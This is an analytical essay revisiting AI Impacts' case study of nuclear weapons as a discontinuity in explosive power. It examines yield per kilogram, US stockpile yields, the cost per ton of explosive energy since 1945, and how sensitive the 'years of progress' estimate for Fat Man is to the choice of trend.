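These were estimates for bombs that nobody had built, and they came from laboratories that stood to gain the work. The last row is for the largest bomb that a B-52 could carry and that could be developed without further testing, which the Defense Department had asked about. Its ratio was lower than that of the existing B41. The estimate of 11 was for a more ambitious design that probably relied on a concept called Ripple. Livermore tried out Ripple in three of the 1962 tests, and its details are still secret. The planners noted that such a bomb might be too wide to be practical.

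Taylor and the laboratories may both have been right, since a design can be possible and still have an awkward shape. Proof would have required tests of tens of megatons in the open air, which the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited. The treaty still allowed underground tests, but the fireball of a 50-megaton bomb has a radius of about three miles, and no mine is deep enough to contain it. Officials told the White House and Congress that very high yields were the one area they could learn little about from underground tests. Wellerstein concludes that the United States had to choose between the treaty and the giant bombs.

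Even without the treaty, the rise had little further to go. At one doubling every 18 months, weapons would have passed Taylor's 6 kilotons per kilogram within a few months of the B41, and the laboratories' 11 in less than two years. By 1965 they would have reached 50, the energy of pure fusion fuel with no bomb around it. Because of these physical limits, the trend had to end in the 1960s, though it could have ended at 11 kilotons per kilogram instead of 5.

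### Why the armed forces wanted smaller warheads

Military demand had begun to turn away from high yields before explosive power per kilogram peaked. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued in 1954 that the upper end of the yield range was more or less complete. He saw little need for anything bigger than 3 megatons if the country could routinely make deliverable warheads of that yield, and he wanted new designs to be smaller.

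The air force did not agree at first. It made a 60-megaton bomb its top priority in 1957, partly to destroy bunkers deep inside mountains. President Eisenhower limited the total yield of the 1958 tests, which ruled out testing the bomb. A scientist at the Sandia laboratory remarked in 1962 that the military would feel good with a few giant bombs in the stockpile, even though no known target justified them.

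Large bombs were at a disadvantage because the area a bomb destroys by blast rises only with the two-thirds power of its yield. By Wellerstein's figures, a 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to 9.4 miles and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. As a reader pointed out, the larger bomb therefore damages more than four times the area. Wellerstein calls it only a little more than twice as damaging because he compares the distances. But the larger bomb weighs roughly ten times as much, and ten separate 10-megaton bombs would cover more than twice the area it does.

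By this rule, modern warheads also perform much better than their energy per kilogram suggests. The W76 releases less than an eighth as much energy per kilogram as the B41, but it can destroy about three-quarters as much area per kilogram, calculated by raising each yield to the two-thirds power and dividing by the weight. By the same measure, the B41 was about 110 times as good as Fat Man, although it released 1,100 times as much energy per kilogram.

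Smaller warheads are also easier to deliver. The first hydrogen bombs were too heavy for any missile, and only the largest aircraft could carry them, one per plane. By the 1970s a single missile could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Designers had to fit a fission trigger, a casing and a heat shield into a few hundred kilograms, which lowers the ratio of yield to weight. A ratio of 0.6 in a 164-kilogram warhead may therefore well be a greater technical achievement than 5.2 in a bomb of nearly five tonnes.

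Accuracy mattered most for hard targets such as missile silos. The pressure at a given point depends on the yield divided by roughly the cube of the distance, so a warhead that lands half as far away needs only an eighth of the yield to produce the same pressure. Better guidance could therefore replace much of the yield, and it also saved weight.

The replacement of the B41 illustrates how little the ratio came to matter. Bombers had to drop it from high altitude, but by 1958 the air force expected them to fly low to avoid radar. Adapting the B41 would have required a new design and new nuclear tests. Between 1963 and 1976, the air force replaced it with the more versatile B53, which weighed almost as much but had about a third of the yield.

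### The stockpile from 1953 to 2026

Official totals show the turn to smaller weapons. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the total yield of the American arsenal for each year from 1945 to 1994, and the number of weapons up to 1961. The 1990 count comes from *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), a fact sheet from NNSA, the agency that maintains the warheads.

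| Year | Weapons | Total yield (megatons) | Average yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | 62 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 1,190 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3,170 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,100 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 490 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 4,519 | 210 |

Hydrogen bombs raised the average yield of a weapon about fiftyfold between 1953 and 1957. The average then fell by two-thirds in three years, while the highest yield per kilogram was still rising. The stockpile's total yield peaked in 1960 and fell by almost half the next year, although the number of weapons grew by a fifth. The armed forces had started filling the stockpile with small weapons while designers were still improving the largest bombs.

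The United States assembled its last completely new nuclear weapon on 31 July 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification of Nuclear Warhead Build Rate Sought*. Its arsenal in 2026 still consists of designs from before then and modified versions of them. The War Zone's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed* reports that the stockpile had shrunk to 3,750 warheads by 2020 and was 3,748 in September 2023, with roughly 2,000 retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. Wellerstein put its total yield at about 2,000 megatons in 2021. That looks too high, because the average warhead would then yield over 500 kilotons, more than the yield of any American missile warhead now in service. Independent estimates for the mid-2020s put the world total at roughly 12,000 warheads, including retired ones, nearly nine-tenths of them Russian or American.

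Estimates of the typical ratio today also differ. Wellerstein places current American weapons between 0.1 and 3 kilotons per kilogram, with most between 2 and 3. *Design of a modern thermonuclear weapon*, by IPFM, an international group of experts on nuclear materials, gives a ratio of about 1 kiloton per kilogram. The figures for the W76 and the B83 fit the IPFM estimate better. The B61-12, a guided bomb that entered production in 2021, yields at most 50 kilotons and weighs about 370 kilograms. Its ratio is 0.13, the same as the Ivy King bomb's in 1952.

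## What a ton of explosive energy cost, 1945 to the present

An explosive can release far more energy per kilogram without making that energy cheaper. The energy available from a kilogram of uranium-235 is fixed, but the price of the uranium depends on the plants and people needed to separate it. By August 1945 the American uranium plants had cost about $1 billion and had produced little more than the 64 kilograms of enriched uranium in Little Boy, at about $16 million a kilogram. A kilogram of TNT cost a little over a dollar, judging by a price from the First World War. Enriched uranium was therefore about 14 million times as expensive per kilogram as TNT. Complete fission would have released about 17 million times as much energy, which would have made its energy slightly cheaper than TNT's. But Little Boy fissioned only 1.4 per cent of its uranium, so the energy it released cost about sixty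 times as much as the same energy from TNT.

AI Impacts looked at cost as well as energy density because some theories of smooth technological progress predict steady gains in value for money much more strongly than steady gains in energy per kilogram. Value for money can be measured in at least three ways. Dollars per ton of TNT equivalent is the closest match to energy per kilogram. Dollars per square mile destroyed is less favourable to the atomic bomb, because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy. The cost of a delivered attack, including aircraft and crews, is more favourable to the atomic bomb, because one bomber replaced more than a hundred.

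All three also depend on whether one uses a bomb's *marginal cost* (the cost of making one more) or its *average cost* (total spending divided by the number of bombs).

### Five prices in 2014 dollars

AI Impacts made five estimates of the cost per ton of TNT equivalent.

| Explosive | Calculation | 2014 dollars per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | $1.18 a pound × 2,000 pounds ÷ 0.42 | 5,600 |
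| TNT | $5.20 a pound × 2,000 pounds | 10,400 |
| Early atomic bomb, marginal cost | $335 million ÷ 20,000 tons | 16,800 |
| Early atomic bomb, average cost | $20 billion ÷ 180,000 tons | 111,000 |
| American plan reported in 2013 | $60 billion ÷ (3,000 weapons × 50,000 tons) | 400 |

The first two prices come from a congressional hearing, where a witness gave 44 cents a pound for TNT and 10 to 15.5 cents for ammonium nitrate. Dividing the ammonium nitrate price by 0.42 adjusts for its lower strength. The 180,000 tons in the fourth row is the combined yield, at 20 kilotons each, of the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll. The last row assumes that every planned weapon has the 50-kiloton yield of the B61-12.

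On these figures, energy from an early atomic bomb cost 1.6 times as much as energy from TNT at the margin and 11 times as much on average. AI Impacts concluded that nuclear weapons may have brought no progress in explosive power per dollar, though it called the evidence weak.

### Correcting the inputs

Several of these inputs are wrong or doubtful. AI Impacts dates the hearing to 1920, but its footnote cites hearings on a 1918 bill, and American consumer prices rose by about a third between those years. If the price is from 1918, 44 cents is about $6.90 in 2014 dollars instead of $5.20. AI Impacts also calculates the price per short ton of 2,000 pounds, but a kiloton is a thousand metric tons. With both corrections, a metric ton of TNT cost about $15,200.

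Bomb-makers mixed ammonium nitrate with TNT, so ammonium nitrate alone is a poor comparison. At the hearing's prices, the usual mixtures cost about $10,000 to $12,000 per ton of TNT equivalent.

The average cost per ton for atomic bombs needs a larger correction. AI Impacts treats the $20 billion as 2014 dollars, but Brookings gives it in 1996 dollars. AI Impacts also quotes an estimate of $26 billion that is in 2014 dollars, which raises the average to $144,000 a ton. Even this figure is too low, because it spreads wartime spending over bombs that the United States finished in 1946 with later money. Brookings counts only four devices by the end of the war: the Trinity device, the two bombs dropped on Japan and one unused bomb. Their combined yield would have been about 78 kilotons, which makes the average about $330,000 a ton.

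The estimate of the marginal cost of a bomb comes from an anecdote. Just before the Nagasaki flight, Admiral Purnell asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb had cost, and Sweeney answered that it was about $25 million. Sweeney was in no position to know, and he may not have meant the cost of making one more bomb. General Groves's accounts, which Brodie and colleagues reproduce, allow a rough check. Groves reported that operating costs, excluding plants and other capital spending, had come to $405 million by August 1945. Divided among four devices, that is about $100 million each, which must be too high for a marginal cost because it includes months when the plants were starting up and producing very little. A figure of $25 million for a bomb from plants in full operation is therefore plausible, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

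AI Impacts also compares a finished atomic bomb with bare explosive, which makes ordinary bombs look too cheap. Brookings puts American spending on all bombs, mines and grenades in the Second World War at $31.5 billion in 1996 dollars, or about $2.8 billion at the time. The US Army Air Forces dropped about two million tons of bombs, which would have cost 67 cents a pound if all the money had gone on them. About half of a typical high-explosive bomb was steel, so each metric ton of explosive in a filled bomb cost at most about $39,000 in 2014 dollars. The real figure was lower, since the money also bought mines, grenades and unused bombs.

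On the other hand, 44 cents a pound is probably too high for TNT in 1945. TNT is made from toluene, which was scarce in the First World War, but by the Second World War American refineries were making toluene in bulk from petroleum. If TNT had fallen to 11 cents a pound, a quarter of the earlier price, a metric ton would have cost about $3,200 in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | AI Impacts | Corrected (2014 dollars per metric ton of TNT equivalent) |
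|---|---|---|
| TNT at 44 cents a pound in 1918 | 10,400 | 15,200 |
| TNT at a supposed 11 cents a pound in 1945 | no estimate | 3,200 |
| Filled conventional bomb | no estimate | at most 39,000 |
| Atomic bomb, marginal cost | 16,800 | about 16,000 |
| Atomic bomb, average to mid-1946 | 111,000 | 144,000 |
| Atomic bomb, average to August 1945 | no estimate | 330,000 |

After the corrections, it is unclear whether atomic bombs or conventional explosives had the lower marginal cost per ton of explosive energy. One more atomic bomb in August 1945 cost about as much per ton as TNT at the 1918 price, five times as much as TNT at the lower price, and perhaps less than a filled conventional bomb. On average cost, the atomic bomb was much more expensive than any of them, by a wider margin than AI Impacts estimated.

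### Ten dollars a pound, delivered

The explosive was a small part of the cost of bombing a city. J. Robert Oppenheimer told a Senate committee in December 1945 that he had seen a figure of $10 for delivering each pound of explosive to the enemy. He did not know whether it was reliable but did not think it was crazy. Ptak (2019), a dealer in old science books, reprints the testimony on his blog. At that rate, two million tons of bombs would have cost $40 billion, or about a seventh of what the United States spent on the whole war, a share that seems reasonable.

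Oppenheimer counted an atomic bomb as 10,000 tons of ordinary explosive, about half its energy, to allow for the way a single large explosion concentrates its damage. Delivering that much ordinary explosive at $10 a pound would cost $200 million, and he said an atomic bomb and its delivery equipment would cost far less. He estimated that atomic bombing was more than 100 times cheaper for the same tonnage and 10 to 100 times cheaper for the same area.

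William Shockley, a physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, estimated in a late 1945 paper that destroying a square mile with atomic bombs cost a hundredth as much as with conventional ones, according to Ptak (2008). Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Manhattan Project's district engineer, told reporters that atomic bombing was cheaper than TNT if you counted the 2,000 bombers needed to drop a similar charge. A newspaper reported his remarks under the headline *Atomic Bombs Are Called Cheaper to Use Than TNT*.

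Nichols's figure of 2,000 bombers and Oppenheimer's of 10,000 tons were both far above the Strategic Bombing Survey's later estimates. The Survey estimated that equivalent ordinary raids would have taken 2,100 tons of bombs for Hiroshima and 1,200 for Nagasaki. At Oppenheimer's $10 a pound, those raids would have cost $42 million and $24 million. A $25 million atomic bomb was therefore cheaper than an ordinary raid on Hiroshima and cost about the same as one on Nagasaki. If the $10 covered only the explosive, and half the bombs' weight was steel, the ordinary raids would have cost half as much and been cheaper than the atomic bomb in both cases.

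The same method gives an estimate of the cost per square mile, using $10 per pound of bombs and two possible prices for the atomic bomb.

| Attack | Cost in 1945 dollars | Cost per square mile destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Average American raid on a Japanese city | $22.6 million | $12.5 million |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | $33.3 million | $2.1 million |
| Hiroshima, bomb at $25 million | $25 million | $5.3 million |
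| Nagasaki, bomb at $25 million | $25 million | $13.9 million |
| Hiroshima, bomb at $1 million | $1 million | $0.21 million |
| Nagasaki, bomb at $1 million | $1 million | $0.56 million |

The atomic rows exclude the cost of the aircraft. Splitting the air force's $76 million for bombers and training between the two attacks would add $38 million to each, although the same bombers could have delivered many more bombs.

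At $25 million a bomb, destroying a square mile cost less than half as much at Hiroshima as in an average raid, and slightly more at Nagasaki. Both attacks cost several times as much per square mile as the Tokyo raid. At about $1 million a bomb, destruction was about 60 times cheaper at Hiroshima than in an average raid and about 20 times cheaper at Nagasaki, which fits Oppenheimer's range of 10 to 100 times cheaper.

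### One million dollars or twenty-five million

The $1 million figure came from Oppenheimer. Brodie and colleagues quoted it in February 1946 as the price to which the bomb should easily fall with existing techniques and plants. Oppenheimer gave the basis for it in a talk in *Atomic Weapons* (1946). He said people might think each bomb cost $1 billion, because the project had cost $2 billion and the United States had dropped two bombs. For any serious program of atomic armament, he said, that estimate was too high by something like a factor of a thousand, which implies about $1 million per bomb.

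This was a rough estimate of scale. A month after the talk, Oppenheimer told the Senate that he could not give an accurate cost, because he did not know it and secrecy would have stopped him from revealing it.

Oppenheimer's figure of $1 million per bomb is a twenty-fifth of Sweeney's, mainly because the two men assumed different levels of production. Sweeney was talking about one of the first bombs ever made, while Oppenheimer had in mind a country that produced them in quantity. In the same talk, Oppenheimer warned that the next war might use thousands or tens of thousands. His figure also could only have been a marginal cost in the 1940s, excluding the cost of building the plants. Groves reported $1.595 billion of capital spending by mid-1945, which would add at least $1 million to each bomb until the United States had made about 1,600. It had about 300 in 1950.

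Brodie showed that the average cost per bomb depends strongly on the number of bombs. If 20 had existed in August 1945, each would have cost $100 million, about as much as a battleship. A million-dollar bomb would cost less than two B-17 bombers, and the money the United States spent on the war would have bought two or three hundred thousand such bombs. He expected supply to matter more than price, just as a battleship commander deciding whether to fire a $3,000 shell at extreme range worries about running out of shells rather than about the cost.

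General Arnold wrote in November 1945 that the bomb's "great unit cost" meant nearly every one had to reach its target. A few months later he called destruction from the air too cheap. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, he claimed in *One World or None* (1946), a collection of essays mostly by scientists, that the B-29s could have done all their damage to Japan in one day with atomic bombs costing $200 million.

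Arnold's $200 million would have bought 200 bombs at Oppenheimer's price of $1 million each, but only eight at Sweeney's price of $25 million. American raids burned out roughly 180 square miles of Japanese cities. Hiroshima and Nagasaki lost an average of 3.25 square miles, so matching the raids would have taken about 55 bombs, more than existed in the summer of 1945. Arnold could have bought that many at Oppenheimer's price, but at Sweeney's they would have cost $1.4 billion, seven times his budget.

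### Cheaper bombs, 1946 to the 1960s

The average cost fell as the plants kept running and the stockpile grew. Dividing the wartime project's $1.9 billion by the 300 bombs of 1950 gives a little over $6 million each, but that figure excludes what the government spent after 1945.

Working backwards from the price of TNT is safer. Three hundred bombs of 20 kilotons each would release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, which would have cost about $7 billion in 1945 dollars at the 1918 price. The whole nuclear program had probably cost much less than that by 1950, so its energy was cheaper on average than TNT at that price. At 11 cents a pound, however, the same TNT would have cost about $1.5 billion, less than the Manhattan Project alone. The average cost of the atomic bomb may therefore have fallen below that of TNT either before or after 1950, depending on the TNT price used.

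Prices from the late 1950s are much less uncertain. In June 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of making nuclear weapons, announced the Plowshare program to find industrial uses for nuclear explosions, such as digging canals and harbours. The program relied on the explosions being a relatively cheap source of energy, according to a fact sheet from NNSS (2023), the organisation that runs the Nevada test site. Companies needed prices to judge whether a project would pay, and *Industrial Development*, a government paper from about 1959, lists three. The table assumes specific yields where the paper gives only "a few" or "a few tens" of kilotons.

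| Device | Price | Yield assumed | Price per ton | Price per ton in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few kilotons, all fission | $500,000 | 3 kilotons | $170 | $1,400 |
| A few tens of kilotons, all fission | $750,000 | 30 kilotons | $25 | $200 |
| Up to 5 megatons, 95 per cent fusion | $1,000,000 | 5 megatons | $0.20 | $1.60 |

Later accounts often quote somewhat lower prices from the 1960s, about $350,000 for a 10-kiloton device and $600,000 for a 2-megaton device. These equal $35 and 30 cents a ton, close to the prices in the table for similar devices.

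The prices were for small numbers of devices, and the cost per explosion would have been substantially lower in bulk. They covered making, placing and firing the device and checking public safety, but not digging the hole. The prices may have been below the full cost, because the Commission wanted customers and the government had already paid for its plants. But TNT at 11 cents a pound could have competed with the largest device only if the device's full cost was some 2,000 times its price.

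Going from a few tens of kilotons to 5 megatons raised the price by a third but multiplied the energy by more than a hundred. These prices suggest that most of the cost was in the fission device and the work of firing it, and that extra fusion yield was almost free. A million dollars in 1945 was worth about $1.6 million in 1959, so even the 5-megaton device cost less than Oppenheimer had predicted for a bomb of the Nagasaki type.

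The weapons in the 2013 plan cost more per ton than the larger Plowshare devices. At $20 million and 50 kilotons each, they cost $400 a ton, about twice as much as the 30-kiloton device and 250 times as much as the 5-megaton one. This is partly because the armed forces no longer sought high yields. The B61-12 replaces a bomb of up to 360 kilotons, and at that yield the same $20 million would be $56 a ton. The $400 figure is rough because the plan included refurbished weapons as well as new ones.

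### The five-trillion-dollar arsenal

Although warheads were cheap, the arsenal as a whole was expensive. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Arms Buildup Cost U.S. $4 Trillion, Study Says* (1995) reported a Brookings study's estimate that the nuclear arms race had cost the United States nearly $4 trillion. Arjun Makhijani, an expert on nuclear waste, told the newspaper that people had presumed nuclear weapons gave the biggest bang for the buck, but "nobody was counting the bucks". The finished study, the 1998 book *Atomic Audit*, raised the total to $5.48 trillion for 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars. That was about 29 per cent of all American military spending, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Reckoning*, and it included aircraft, missiles, defences, secrecy, waste and compensation for victims.

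In *Atomic Audit*, Schwartz lists mistaken beliefs about cost-effectiveness among the reasons the arsenal grew far beyond what many leaders thought necessary. AI Impacts takes the dispute over cost-effectiveness as weak evidence that nuclear weapons were not radically cheaper or more expensive than other weapons.

That may be true of their military value, but not of their energy. Dividing the entire $5.48 trillion by the 20,491 megatons of the 1960 stockpile gives $267 a ton, or about $400 in 2014 dollars, which is an eighth of the price of bare TNT at 11 cents a pound. Even this overstates the cost, because it charges 56 years of submarines, radars and clean-up to the weapons of a single year. Each ton of yield was cheap, but the United States bought billions of tons, so it could still have spent far too much on nuclear weapons.

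### When the price broke its trend

Energy per kilogram jumped in August 1945, but energy per dollar did not clearly improve until the 1950s. The price fell most for hydrogen bombs, which entered service in 1954. The cost of a delivered attack may have fallen earlier. At the marginal cost of $25 million, the Hiroshima attack was at best 1.7 times cheaper than the raid it replaced. With a million-dollar bomb, it would have been about 40 times cheaper, not counting the aircraft. Cost per square mile destroyed fell later than cost per ton, because a 5-megaton explosion releases 333 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb but destroys only about 48 times the area.

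AI Impacts did not calculate a discontinuity in cost because it had no long series of earlier prices, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. If TNT fell from $15,200 a ton in 1918 to $3,200 in 1945, its price was halving every twelve years. By that trend, a price of $1.60 in 1959 was about 117 years early, which counts as a large discontinuity. The $3,200 figure is only a supposition, but the result would stay above the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity unless the price of explosives had been halving every two years or so, which is hard to believe of an industrial chemical.

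This treats fourteen years of falling prices as one step, which is the harder problem. Bombs became cheaper as production grew, fission designs improved and then fusion arrived, so prices may have followed a steep new downward trend, with no single jump large enough to qualify. A list of what each model cost to build between 1946 and 1955 would show how much of the fall came at once with the hydrogen bomb.

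## Measuring the size of the jump, 2014 to 2020

Records of explosives' energy per kilogram go back more than a thousand years, unlike records of their cost. AI Impacts published its case study of explosives on December 31, 2014, and revised it until December 2020. AI Impacts calculated that Fat Man was about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend.

The data behind this figure are thin. The researchers took dates from an online timeline of explosives and strengths from an online encyclopedia's table of relative effectiveness factors, which comes with a warning not to treat it as precise. They left out many improvements between 800 and 1942. This doesn't affect the calculation, because their method uses only the first and last points of a trend, but the result therefore depends on three explosives: black powder in 800 (about 0.5 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram), hexanitrobenzene in 1942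 (1.8 times), and Fat Man in 1945 (4,500 times).

### Reproducing the figure

If strength grew exponentially from 0.5 to 1.8 over 1,142 years, the yearly growth rate was

$$\frac{\ln(1.8/0.5)}{1{,}142} \approx 0.00112$$

or about 0.11 per cent, which is one doubling every 620 years. Going from 1.8 to 4,500 at the same rate takes

$$\frac{\ln(4{,}500/1.8)}{0.00112} \approx 7{,}000\ \text{years}$$

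Subtracting the three years between 1942 and 1945 makes no visible difference.

The project's early posts put the jump at 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2015) explained it with tree stumps. The weight of explosive needed to blow up one stump in the year 800 could blow up more than three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later. In a footnote, she counted fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years, then more than eleven at once. At exactly two doublings in 1,100 years, or one every 550 years, eleven more would take 6,050 years. The unrounded numbers, about 1.85 and 11.3, give 6,700 years, so rounding may explain much of the difference between the two estimates. Hsu (2015) repeated the lower figure in a press article, *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, while AI Impacts was offering $50 to $500 for further examples of sudden progress.

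### Hexanitrobenzene and RDX

The most doubtful input is hexanitrobenzene. AI Impacts says it verified that no explosive before Fat Man had a higher factor. That check guards against setting the old record too low, but it does not show that hexanitrobenzene existed in 1942. Chemists appear to have first made it in 1966. It also decomposes quickly in moist air, which would have made it a poor filling for a shell. AI Impacts' methodology is to report the best figure it is confident of at each date, and hexanitrobenzene probably does not meet that standard.

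RDX is a safer benchmark. Kristensen (2023), in *Discovery and structural elucidation of RDX and HMX*, follows its manufacture from the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth. With a factor of 1.60 and the patent date of 1899, the sum becomes

$$1{,}099 \times \frac{\ln(4{,}500/1.60)}{\ln(1.60/0.5)} - 46 \approx 7{,}500\ \text{years}$$

PETN, which is slightly older and slightly stronger, gives about 7,200. The mistake therefore hardly matters. Correcting it makes the jump a little larger, with the ratio between Fat Man and the best chemical explosive rising from 2,500 to about 2,800.

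### What the number of years depends on

Other choices matter far more. The table repeats the calculation with different starting points, end points and curves.

| Earlier trend | Growth per year | Size of the 1945 jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Black powder (0.5) to hexanitrobenzene, as AI Impacts has it | 0.11% | 7,000 |
| The same, with black powder at 0.55 | 0.10% | 7,500 |
| Black powder (0.5) to RDX | 0.11% | 7,500 |
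| Guncotton, 1846, to RDX | 0.71% | 1,100 |
| Nitroglycerin, 1847, to hexanitrobenzene | 0.16% | 4,800 |
| Nitroglycerin, 1847, to RDX | 0.07% | 10,800 |
| Gunpowder to RDX, by energy released instead of effectiveness | 0.04% | 19,000 |
| Black powder (0.5) to hexanitrobenzene, as a straight line | 0.0011 times TNT | 4 million |

Chemists made guncotton and nitroglycerin about a year apart, yet starting from one gives an estimate of the jump ten times larger than starting from the other. AI Impacts reports that a straight line, or an exponential that ignores the early gunpowder, would still give a jump of more than three thousand years. The straight line actually gives a far larger figure.

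The answers vary so much because the strength of explosives never grew at a steady 0.11 per cent a year. It stayed flat for about a thousand years, rose nearly threefold in the 1840s, and then hardly changed for another century. An exponential curve can pass through the first and last points, but it fits almost none of the history between them. AI Impacts argues that its missing data are unlikely to change the trend, because early explosives all had factors of roughly 1 to 3. That range supports the claim that progress was small, but it doesn't support any particular growth rate.

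The fitted curve also extends beyond what chemistry allows. The most energetic chemical reaction releases perhaps fifty times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and explosives improving at 0.11 per cent a year would reach that level in about 3,000 years. No chemical explosive carrying all its own ingredients could reach the strengths covered by the other 4,000 years of the estimate, so "7,000 years of progress" can't mean that chemical explosives would eventually have matched Fat Man.

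Comparing Fat Man with other cases in the collection shows the same weakness. AI Impacts (2015) lists a balloon that rose to 7,280 metres in 1803, when the previous record on the list was 4,000 metres, set in 1784. The flight less than doubled the record, but the project counts it as a discontinuity of 1,693 years because record altitudes had risen so slowly before balloons. Measured in years of progress, Fat Man's jump is only about four times as large as the balloon's.

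The ratio is much more reliable than the result in years. Fat Man released 2,500 to 2,800 times as much energy per kilogram as the best chemical explosive, depending on which explosive counts as the best. Counting only Fat Man's blast energy would roughly halve this ratio, and using the total weight of the older bombs instead of just their explosive could roughly double it, so every reasonable version is above a thousand. In the exponential calculation, changing the bomb's strength by a factor of two changes the result by only about 620 years, about as much as a 10% change in the figure for black powder in the year 800.

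### The same event on other scales

Energy per kilogram is one measure among several. The table compares Fat Man with what came before it, except where it names Hiroshima.

| Measure | Before | Atomic bomb | Improvement (times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram of explosive material alone | RDX, 1.6 times TNT | Plutonium, 3.4 million times TNT | 2.1 million |
| Energy per kilogram of the whole bomb | Grand Slam, 0.66 times TNT | 4,500 times TNT | 6,800 |
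| Energy of the largest aircraft bomb | Grand Slam, 6.5 tons | 21,000 tons | 3,200 |
| Energy per kilogram, as AI Impacts compares it | Hexanitrobenzene, 1.8 times TNT | 4,500 times TNT | 2,500 |
| Damage per bomber | Equivalent ordinary raid | One aircraft | 125; 220 at Hiroshima |
| Area destroyed per bomber | Tokyo raid | One aircraft | 32; 83 at Hiroshima |
| Largest man-made explosion | Halifax, 2.9 kilotons | 21 kilotons | 7 |
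| Energy per dollar, marginal cost | TNT or filled bombs | $25 million a bomb | 0.2 to 2.4 |
| Energy per dollar, average cost to August 1945 | TNT or filled bombs | All wartime spending | 0.01 to 0.12 |

An improvement below 1 means that the atomic bomb was worse.

The jump in total energy is small because anyone can make a bigger explosion by piling up more explosive, so the record for conventional explosions depends mainly on how much explosive people have gathered in one place. The 1917 Halifax explosion came from a ship filled with existing kinds of explosive. In 1947 the British set off about 6,700 tons of surplus ammunition on the German island of Heligoland, which released 3.2 kilotons, barely more than Halifax. An American test in 1985, apparently the largest planned conventional explosion, released about 4 kilotons.

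An aircraft bomb can't grow in that way because a plane has to lift it. For these bombs, the jump in energy per kilogram is again in the thousands. Grand Slam weighed more than twice as much as Fat Man but released about one three-thousandth of the energy.

Measured in years of earlier progress, though, the jump in aircraft bombs looks modest. The first bomb dropped from an aeroplane in war, in Libya in 1911, weighed about two kilograms. Grand Slam, 33 years later, was some 3,250 times as powerful, assuming the first bomb was all TNT. Fat Man then multiplied the record by another 3,200. At the earlier rate, that is about 33 years of progress, a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. This trend is crude, since it has only two points, but it gives a far smaller jump than AI Impacts' trend, on which a similar factor equals 7,000 years of progress.

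Damage per bomber rose less than explosive energy per bomber, because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its yield, and because incendiary raids were already very destructive.

Energy per dollar barely changed because the cost of plutonium offset most of the gain in energy per kilogram. At $25 million, Fat Man cost about $5,400 per kilogram, while an ordinary American bomb cost at most about $1.50, some 3,600 times less.

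Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, treats this near-equality as a clue to when progress is smooth. (Her yield of 200 kilotons for the early bomb must be a slip for 20, since the $21 million she quotes for the same energy in TNT fits only the smaller figure.) For the bomb, she rejects the theory that people start projects as soon as they become worth the money, so that nothing new is ever a sudden bargain. Physicists had mostly thought such a weapon impossible a few years earlier, so nobody had been waiting for the price to come down.

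She finds it more plausible that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and that there are usually many small improvements to find. Measures close to what people want should then rise smoothly, while narrower ones jump. The project's later figures fit this guess. Large discontinuities appeared in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends in how well a product did its main job. However, six trends is a very small sample, and the researchers had picked trends they suspected of jumping.

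The bomb is an awkward example for the theory because damage per bomber, which matters more to an air force than energy per kilogram, still rose about a hundredfold. Grace allows for this, noting that one aircraft replaced many and that the aircraft and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried.

*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the cost per death. It takes a figure of £5,000 per firebombing death from a thesis, tentatively converts it to $10,000, and assumes that each atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. On those figures, the atomic attacks cost about as much per death as firebombing, even when the whole cost of the Manhattan Project is included. At the wartime exchange rate, £5,000 would be about $20,000, which makes the atomic bombs look cheaper by comparison. Published death tolls for Hiroshima and Nagasaki put the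 atomic attacks at $8,600 to $20,000 per death, so the two methods do look roughly equal. The Tokyo raid cost far less than either, around $400 per death if J. Robert Oppenheimer's figure of $10 a pound is right.

A reader of the essay objected to measuring in dollars or tons at all, because military planners don't think in those terms, and proposed measuring the time needed to destroy each target. That measure would depend heavily on how many bombs a country had.

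### The energy gap and the chain reaction

AI Impacts says the jump seems to come from the enormous gap between the energies of chemical and nuclear reactions, rather than directly from the chain reaction. Grace adds that older explosives also worked by chain reactions, which is loosely true, since each layer of TNT sets off the next.

The table of fuels that Grace reproduces shows a clear gap between chemical and nuclear energy, with no entries between 142 and 583,529 megajoules per kilogram. The lower figure is for hydrogen, which has the most energy per kilogram of the chemical fuels listed, not counting the mass of the oxygen it burns. The higher figure is for the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, which has the least of the nuclear entries.

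Fat Man, however, released about 18,800 megajoules per kilogram of total bomb weight, which is well inside the empty range because plutonium was such a small part of that weight. The gap explains why an enormous jump was possible, but how much of it the first bomb achieved depended on engineering.

The chain reaction cannot account for the size of the jump. If neutrons multiplied just as they do in plutonium, but each split nucleus released only the 10 electronvolts that a TNT molecule does, the bomb would be weaker than the same mass of TNT.

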